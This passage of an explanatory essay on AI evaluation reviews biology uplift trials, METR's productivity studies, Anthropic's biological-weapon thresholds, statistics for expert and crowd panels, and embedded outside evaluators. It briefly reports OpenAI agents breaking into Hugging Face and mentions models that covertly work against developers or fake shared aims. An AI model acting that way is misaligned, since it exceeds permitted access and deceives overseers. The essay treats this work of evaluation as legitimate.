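Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did (6.6%), as did four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%). The uplift was therefore 5.2 ÷ 6.6, or 0.79.

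| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

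The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so chance could explain each difference.

### What the trial can't exclude

The main result leaves open whether AI helped. Its 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the uplift would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

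The trial was so imprecise because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The forecasters predicted an uplift of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which lies inside the interval, so the trial doesn't refute that prediction. But they also predicted a gain of 15 percentage points, which was almost certainly wrong, because the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. A rise from 4% to 10% would fit both intervals. AI may therefore have more than doubled a novice's chances while leaving about nine in ten novices unable to finish.

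To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated an uplift of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped. For the core tasks it estimated 1.32, well above the 0.79 in the raw data, because the model also uses data from the tasks where the AI group did better. Combining tasks is a sensible way to use scarce data, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

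Participants with AI also seemed to get further before they stopped. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will lead at most later steps. Getting further would still matter if a real attacker had more than eight weeks.

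The best guess from this evidence is a modest benefit. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models do not give people like its participants a very large benefit, but it is weak evidence against a doubling.

### Novices at a computer

The same month, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten participants, from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet.

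The headline finding is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, which differs slightly from uplift as defined above for Active Site's trial. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy without AI was about 5%, so the odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 20.8 to 95, which is a success rate of 18% and an uplift of about 3.5. The effect is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

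One of the benchmarks was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. When Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even on questions within their own specialities. The test is hard partly because each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed one time in 32.

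In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5.1% on this test without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts without AI scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

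This doesn't quite show that AI turns novices into experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, and more time might have raised the experts' scores. The difference in time can't explain the uplift, because the novices without AI had the same time limit and still did very badly. The experts also worked without AI, so the study can't show how far ahead they would be with it.

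### When the person makes the model worse

Novices with AI often did worse than the models on their own, and many participants would have scored higher by submitting a good model's answer unchanged. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for models alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, they scored 42.2%, compared with 60.5% for models alone.

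This may be partly because they couldn't tell when the model was right. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify its output, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers. People who deferred to the AI more tended to score higher. A novice who checks an answer against a poor understanding of the subject may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The study has one apparent counterexample. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, this is weak evidence that people add something, because the study used only 18 of these questions and the researchers stopped using the test early after a few participants found questions from it posted online.

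The paper's abstract states that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the detailed results show only that these participants gave no sign of difficulty in their written comments, so some may have met refusals and not mentioned them.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested biology novices and offered them many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The choice of model therefore explains little of the gap between their uplifts of about 3.5 and 1.4.

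The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Both groups of Active Site's participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Cell culture depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet it produced some of the trial's best evidence that AI helped. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. The researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, so this result could be due to chance. The AI group did slightly worse on molecular cloning, which includes a lot of planning on a screen. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences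 for this task and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner, but they didn't ask for the right ones any sooner.

Task format probably matters more. An expert has already written each benchmark question in the right technical language and included the relevant facts, so a novice can paste it into a chatbot without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and describe them, and this is the part of the job that novices are worst at.

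Laboratory tasks also consist of many steps, and if AI helped equally at every step, its effect should grow with the number of steps. Suppose people get each of ten steps right 80% of the time without AI and 90% with it. Their chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 35%, an uplift of more than threefold. The modest result therefore suggests that AI helped less at the steps where people got stuck.

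What the comparison group receives can matter just as much. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices averaged 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that was not significant. Much of AI's advantage elsewhere may therefore have come from finding the right source, but this result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left a required part of the task out of the instructions.

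Skill with AI may explain some of the rest. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but about 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. In the other study, some participants were new to biology but had experience prompting or evaluating models, while about half of Active Site's participants studied biological subjects. "Novices" in the two studies could therefore have nearly opposite combinations of skills.

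In Active Site's trial, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Skill with AI may still have mattered, because the estimate was very imprecise and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking them.

Task format is the most plausible explanation, but it is not established, because nobody has yet given the same novices both a set of benchmark questions and the corresponding laboratory work.

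### What participants believe

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so a survey is a poor substitute for eight weeks in a laboratory, though it would be much cheaper. Active Site asked participants in the second and eighth weeks how much AI helped, or would have helped. Those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while those with AI became less convinced that it did, so the two groups ended up further apart about the same tools. The people without AI could imagine an ideal assistant, while the others had spent weeks with one that sometimes gave them the wrong DNA sequence.

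Zhang and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. When novices with AI were 100% confident, they averaged about 45% accuracy, compared with about 35% for equally confident novices without it. AI made people more confident and more accurate, but they were still far too confident.

Experts can misjudge uplift too. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR chose at random whether they could use AI for each task.

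| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 80. The speed uplift was 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. The 95% interval for the extra time ran from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the gap between the programmers' estimate and the measured time is hard to dismiss.

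These programmers were experts in their own code but less expert in the AI tools, and only 44% had used the main AI editor before. They may have had little to gain from a model that had less information about their projects than they did. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers or later models.

The result is out of date as a measure of AI, and METR (2026) has tried to replace it. Its second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%).

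METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Participants' beliefs about AI now affected which tasks the trial could measure. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

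METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed programmers up materially. This is likely, but the evidence is mainly the missing tasks and conversations with participants, since both intervals include no change.

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about what AI had done for their work. The median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Someone might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but gain very little because the chart wasn't worth a week of work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them,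 and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Records of output don't depend on memory, but they have other problems. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The assumption may well be wrong, because AI often writes longer code than a person would.

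### From trials to risk decisions

Developers use uplift studies to decide which safeguards a model needs, and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

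Each threshold therefore specifies whose skills matter. A trial with undergraduates provides evidence about CB-1 but little about CB-2, where the worry is that a model could give capable biologists something they lack.

Anthropic's trials for Mythos Preview used biologists with doctorates. In one trial, participants tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and neither they nor the model alone produced a plan without critical shortcomings, but experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies people's existing abilities. That may be right, but the experts' plans are evidence of uplift only if the same experts would have done worse without the model.

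Participants with doctorates averaged 0.64 of the available score with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, an uplift of 1.7, but no plan was fully viable. If the trial had counted only fully viable plans, both success rates would have been zero and the uplift, their ratio, would have been undefined. Partial scores are more informative here, but graders have to decide how much credit to give a plan that would still fail.

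Comparisons between models raise the same difficulty. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The newer model was clearly more helpful, but a plan with four critical errors may fail just as surely as one with seven. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, far above the expert baseline of 22.1%. The contrast with the trial results is another reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what people can do with a model.

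The baseline also affects these figures. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker. Suppose 10% of people succeed with 2023 tools, 20% with last year's model and 25% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 2.5 against the 2023 tools but only 1.25 against last year's model. The older baseline is better for judging the total danger from AI, because small improvements can add up to a large one without any single release looking alarming. The newer baseline is better for judging how much one release adds.

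Trial results are only one part of the decision. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence from trials, red teaming and automated tests, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied strong safeguards anyway, including filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 because experts had found the model weak at new approaches and at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

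Applying safeguards under uncertainty makes sense because these trials are imprecise. A developer who required a statistically significant result before acting would usually miss even a doubling of the odds in a trial like Active Site's. But safeguards can also block legitimate biologists, and a developer who assumes the worst has less reason to pay for a better trial.

In its card for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic again judged that the CB-2 threshold had not been crossed, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, published in September, explains that the company releases one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

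MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants, develop new CB-2 tests with other organisations and commission independent risk assessments. The request is reasonable because models now do so well on many automated tests that a higher score adds little information. Human trials are also limited at the CB-2 level, because they need graders who can recognise a workable plan for something nobody has made before.

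The largest gap is in laboratory trials of uplift among experienced biologists, which seem to be missing from the published research even though these biologists are the people most likely to turn a model's advice into a working result. Active Site tested novices in the laboratory, and Anthropic tested biologists by judging their written plans.

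## Choosing evaluators for a given question

An organiser has to decide what question to answer before deciding whom to recruit. Active Site recruited people who had barely worked in a laboratory to find out whether AI helps such people. Epoch AI wanted to know whether a model could do its own staff's jobs, so it had them grade draft articles. Neither group would have been much use in the other study.

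| Question | Evaluators | What they need | Main error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will users like it? | People from the intended audience | Their own tasks, and a follow-up some days later | They reward flattery and polish |
| Is it correct? | Domain experts, or a program if one can check the answer | Time, reference works and a record of what the model did | They miss omissions and well-disguised errors |
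| Would a professional accept it? | People who would have to use, sign or maintain the work | Criteria they wrote before seeing any output | They treat the habits of one workplace as quality |
| Can someone make it cause harm? | Specialist red teamers working with domain experts and members of targeted groups | The model with and without safeguards, and many hours | They find nothing and conclude that nothing is there |
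| Does it help a novice? | Novices as participants, experts as graders | A comparison group with the internet alone | Too few people succeed, or graders reward fluent plans that would fail |

Many evaluations need several of these groups. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to explain mortgages. Customers can tell whether they followed the explanation, a mortgage adviser can check the interest rates, and a compliance officer can decide whether the bank could legally send the explanation. If the bank averaged all their ratings into one score, a clear explanation could offset a wrong interest rate. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o in April 2025, when it treated signs that users liked the model as evidence that it was ready.

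### Many cheap ratings or a few expert ones

Experts cost more, so an organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between a few expert ratings and many cheap ones. Bias is the amount by which a group's ratings are too high or too low on average. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much individual ratings scatter around that average. For *n* independent ratings of the same thing,

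expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ *n*

In this invented example, crowd ratings have a bias of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and cost $1 each. Expert ratings have a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and cost $20 each.

| Budget | Crowd ratings | Crowd's squared error | Expert ratings | Experts' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 1 | 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65 |
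| $60 | 60 | 0.25 + 0.017 = 0.267 | 3 | 0.01 + 0.213 = 0.223 |
| $200 | 200 | 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.255 | 10 | 0.01 + 0.064 = 0.074 |

The crowd does better with $20, because one expert's rating is too noisy to rely on, but the experts do much better with $200. The crowd's error can't fall below 0.25 however many people the organiser pays, because more ratings do not remove bias.

The crowd looks better if the organiser only wants to compare two models. If crowdworkers overrate both models by 0.5, the bias disappears when the organiser subtracts one average from the other. Splitting the $200 equally between the models then gives a squared error of 0.02 for the crowd and 0.256 for the experts. But the bias cancels completely only if it is the same for both models. If crowdworkers overrate one model more than the other because it sounds more confident, part of the bias remains.

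The formula also assumes that ratings are independent. Ten ratings from one strict expert all reflect that expert's strictness, so the organiser should buy one rating from each of ten experts instead.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, a study of the pronoun "they", shows that adding evaluators can correct scattered mistakes but not shared ones. A majority vote of 48 people was 86.2% correct, although the two groups in the vote averaged only 68.5% and 80.8%. Many of their mistakes were scattered, so other people outvoted them. But many participants also made the same mistake with words such as "everyone". The instructions classified these as plural, while participants often treated them as a general singular, and a larger crowd would have repeated that answer.

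The crowd may have had good reason to disagree with the answer key, since the researcher decided that the instructions were inconsistent and revised the categories for future work. When evaluators depart from an answer key in the same way, it is therefore worth finding out why before calling it bias.

### Using experts to correct cheaper verdicts

Organisers rarely know a panel's bias in advance. They can estimate it by having experts judge a random sample of the answers that crowdworkers or an LLM judge have already marked, then apply the correction to the whole set:

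corrected rate = cheap rate on all answers + (expert rate − cheap rate) on the sample

Suppose an LLM judge marks 10,000 answers for serious errors, and experts mark a random 100 of them. The table compares two invented judges.

| | Weak judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the experts find in the sample | 18 | 18 |
| Errors the judge finds in the sample | 8 | 16 |
| Answers on which judge and experts disagree | 14 | 6 |
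| Judge's error rate on all 10,000 answers | 9% | 17% |
| Corrected error rate | 19% | 19% |
| 95% margin of error (points) | ±7.1 | ±4.8 |

The experts' 100 verdicts alone would give an error rate of 18%, with a margin of ±7.5 points. The correction fixes the weak judge's bias, but that judge's 10,000 verdicts add almost no precision. With the better judge, the result is about as precise as 250 expert verdicts. A cheap judge is therefore worth adding only if it mostly agrees with the experts about individual answers.

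The expert sample has to be random. If experts review only the answers that the judge flagged, they can catch its false alarms but will never see the errors it missed. An organiser who compares several models also needs a sample from each, because the judge may be more lenient towards one model's style. The correction applies only to the overall rate, so it can't show which of the other 9,900 answers are wrong.

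Another mixed design, escalation, sends difficult answers to experts. Organisers usually treat disagreement among the cheaper evaluators as the sign of difficulty, which saves money but misses errors that none of them noticed. In the earlier example, three lay users each notice a quarter of the serious errors. If experts review every answer that at least one of the three objects to, they will see about 12 of 20 errors, and the other 8 will pass with unanimous approval. Also sending the experts a random sample of the unanimously approved answers would reveal that errors are being missed.

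### Building an LLM judge from expert standards

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious mixed design. Its five authors all work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they had an interest in a favorable result.

Forum AI first interviewed senior practitioners about real AI outputs and turned their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts then applied the standards without seeing each other's verdicts, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. A larger group considers cases of deep disagreement and votes if necessary. Finally, Forum AI adjusted an LLM judge to match the experts' labels as closely as possible.

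The trial concerned how AI models report the news. The table shows results on answers that Forum AI had set aside for testing. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels that the judge reproduced, and 1 is a perfect score.

| What they labelled | Agreement between the two experts (alpha) | LLM judge against the experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
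| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean of answers that aren't neutral | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results for a first trial, although agreement on political lean fell just short of Forum AI's minimum of 0.67. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the judge reproduces expert consensus about as well as experts agree with each other. The table can't support that comparison, because alpha subtracts the agreement expected by chance and F1 doesn't.

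They also tested whether a capable model could rate sources well without the experts. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each wrote their own rating scheme. The rankings from Forum AI's judge had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.59 for Codex and 0.27 for Claude Code. The gap was wider for identifying bad sources, where Cohen's kappa was 0.79 for Forum AI's judge, 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code.

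This shows that a model won't necessarily infer a panel's standards, which is unsurprising because the experts' categories defined what counted as a bad source and the agents weren't given the experts' labels. A more useful comparison would give an ordinary model the finished standards and measure how much the further adjustment adds. The agents also got just one round of revision, so the experiment only weakly supports the paper's claim that better prompts can't replace expert reasoning.

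The judge did much worse on whole answers than on single sources. Its scores for an answer's overall sourcing correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores, and that number would matter most to a company comparing complete answers. This may be partly because most answers cite a similar mix of sources, which would leave few real differences to rank.

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards, and that settling every dispute hides real ambiguity. The three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies showed how large such differences can be. Forum AI plans to test other panels and to record ambiguous cases as ambiguous.

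### Checking that the experts are experts

All these designs depend on experts who know the subject. In the pronoun study, crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English did no better than the others. Local students, whom the researcher had chosen for their performance in linguistics classes, scored about 12 points higher.

The case for local recruitment is weaker than that gap suggests. The local group had only seven people, and their lead over the crowdworkers could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Two of the seven had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have prepared them for the task.

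The researcher also selected people by performance, first dropping those who did worse than chance on the items that required extra context, then keeping the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people, 18 of them crowdworkers, averaged 78.5%. That average overstates how well selection works, because the same answers determined both who stayed and how well they scored. Organisers should test candidates on separate questions.

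A short test can still let in many people who pass by luck. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are experts, who answer 80% of the test questions correctly, while the other 900 answer 50% correctly.

| Test | Experts who pass | Others who pass | Others' share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 correct | 68 | 49 | 42% |
| 15 of 20 correct | 80 | 19 | 19% |

The 10-question test rejects about 95% of non-experts, but so many non-experts apply that they still fill two fifths of the places. A longer test reduces that proportion. Checking degrees, licences or work history first also reduces it, because a larger share of the people who take the test are then experts.

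Even a real expert may be careless or tired, so organisers should also measure performance during the evaluation. They can plant known errors among the answers. If evaluators catch 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and find 9 real errors in 100 answers, the true number of real errors is probably nearer 15 (9 ÷ 0.6). This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones and that the evaluators raise no false alarms. Organisers can also give evaluators a few answers twice, without telling them, to measure how consistent their judgements are.

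Long experience is not always enough either. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is valid when a field has regular patterns and the expert has practiced for a long time with feedback. A radiologist can learn from later biopsies which scans showed cancer. An editor who judges whether articles are politically neutral rarely gets such feedback, so the neutrality standard in Forum AI's own trial may rest on less reliable expertise. A biologist who grades a plan for a weapon that nobody has built has the same problem.

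Forum AI's screening partly addresses this. Candidates work through both already scored and ambiguous cases, and Forum AI checks how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not whether their answers match its own. This may exclude people who rely on reputation, but it gives Forum AI's staff a lot of influence over what counts as good reasoning.

### Bringing outsiders into the company

Few outsiders know enough to judge whether a company's most advanced models are safe, and the company controls most of the evidence. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into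 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even a highly skilled tester could not have found that problem in time with access to only the finished model.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

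Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. Expertise includes knowing how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence includes holding no equity in the company.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

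Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

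Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't weigh those interpretations themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgment. The evaluators' knowledge and ties to the company therefore matter more when the company withholds more evidence.

OpenAI chose four assessors in November, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
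|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
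| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that limit what the public will learn. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. The public report can therefore help people judge the released models, but it can't directly address concerns about internal ones.

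Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only its staff have. Apollo can still report a refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

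Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify when the finding concerns a model people already rely on.

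### Expertise against independence

People who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. Someone who left OpenAI last year may know where its tests are weak, but may also have friends there or hope to return.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses many conflicts of interest. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. For METR's Anthropic assessment, the answer was "No", which was correct as the question is worded, even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the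 previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI even though Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Anthropic may have sold the stake since. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. These ties could bias an assessment for or against OpenAI. They don't prove that any assessment was biased, but they give readers a reason to want the evidence as well as the verdict.

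A ban on everyone with past ties to the company would probably exclude too much expertise. Former employees are hard to replace, so disclosure and a waiting period seem reasonable for them. Someone who is negotiating for a job, by contrast, can step out of the evaluation until the talks end. This usually does the company little harm and removes an obvious reason to doubt the evaluation.

Using several evaluators would also help. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. Its other conditions include editorial control, protection from retaliation, and no payment that depends on the findings. If Goodfire and METR reached the same conclusion despite their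 different skills and ties, that conclusion would be more convincing than if only one of them had reached it.

Several evaluators can still share a bias if the company selects them all. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if it accepts no payment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would weaken the incentive to please the company, but the body would need enough experts of its own to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

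The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks for experienced outside evaluators, and the EU's AI Office now plans to score them on their qualifications and independence. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should have both domain expertise and evaluation skills, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

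Separate scores for qualification and independence would be more useful than one total. An evaluator should not pass on independence alone if they can't recognise a dangerous protocol, or on a doctorate if they own shares in the company. Access also needs its own assessment, since the company decides how much the evaluator gets. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

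### What to report about a panel

Readers can judge a result much better if the organisers publish the following:

- How many evaluators took part, what qualified them and how the organisers checked. "Expert" can mean a student or someone with 30 years of practice.
- The exact question and instructions. People who look for factual errors may ignore missing information, and red teamers tend to find the harms they were told to look for.
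- The time and tools available. An expert with three minutes and no references may miss what a lay user could look up.
- Whether evaluators knew or guessed which outputs came from AI, since this can change their ratings.
- How many planted errors they caught. Without this, a low error count may mean either a good model or inattentive evaluators.
- Each evaluator's verdicts, recorded before any discussion, and the rule for combining them. An average can hide two incompatible standards, and a majority vote can discard the one person who noticed an error.
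- For an LLM judge, whose verdicts the developers used to calibrate it and how well it matches them on new answers. Agreement with crowdworkers doesn't imply agreement with experts.
- For repeated evaluations, results on unchanged models, because evaluators' standards can rise over time.
- For red teaming, the hours worked and the approaches tried. A report that testers found nothing means little if they hardly searched.
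- Payments, investments, and past or prospective jobs with the company or its competitors. A question about current employment alone would miss most of these.
- What access the evaluators requested, what the company refused, and which conclusions depend on redacted evidence. Readers can then tell whether the evaluators looked and found no problem or never had the chance to look.
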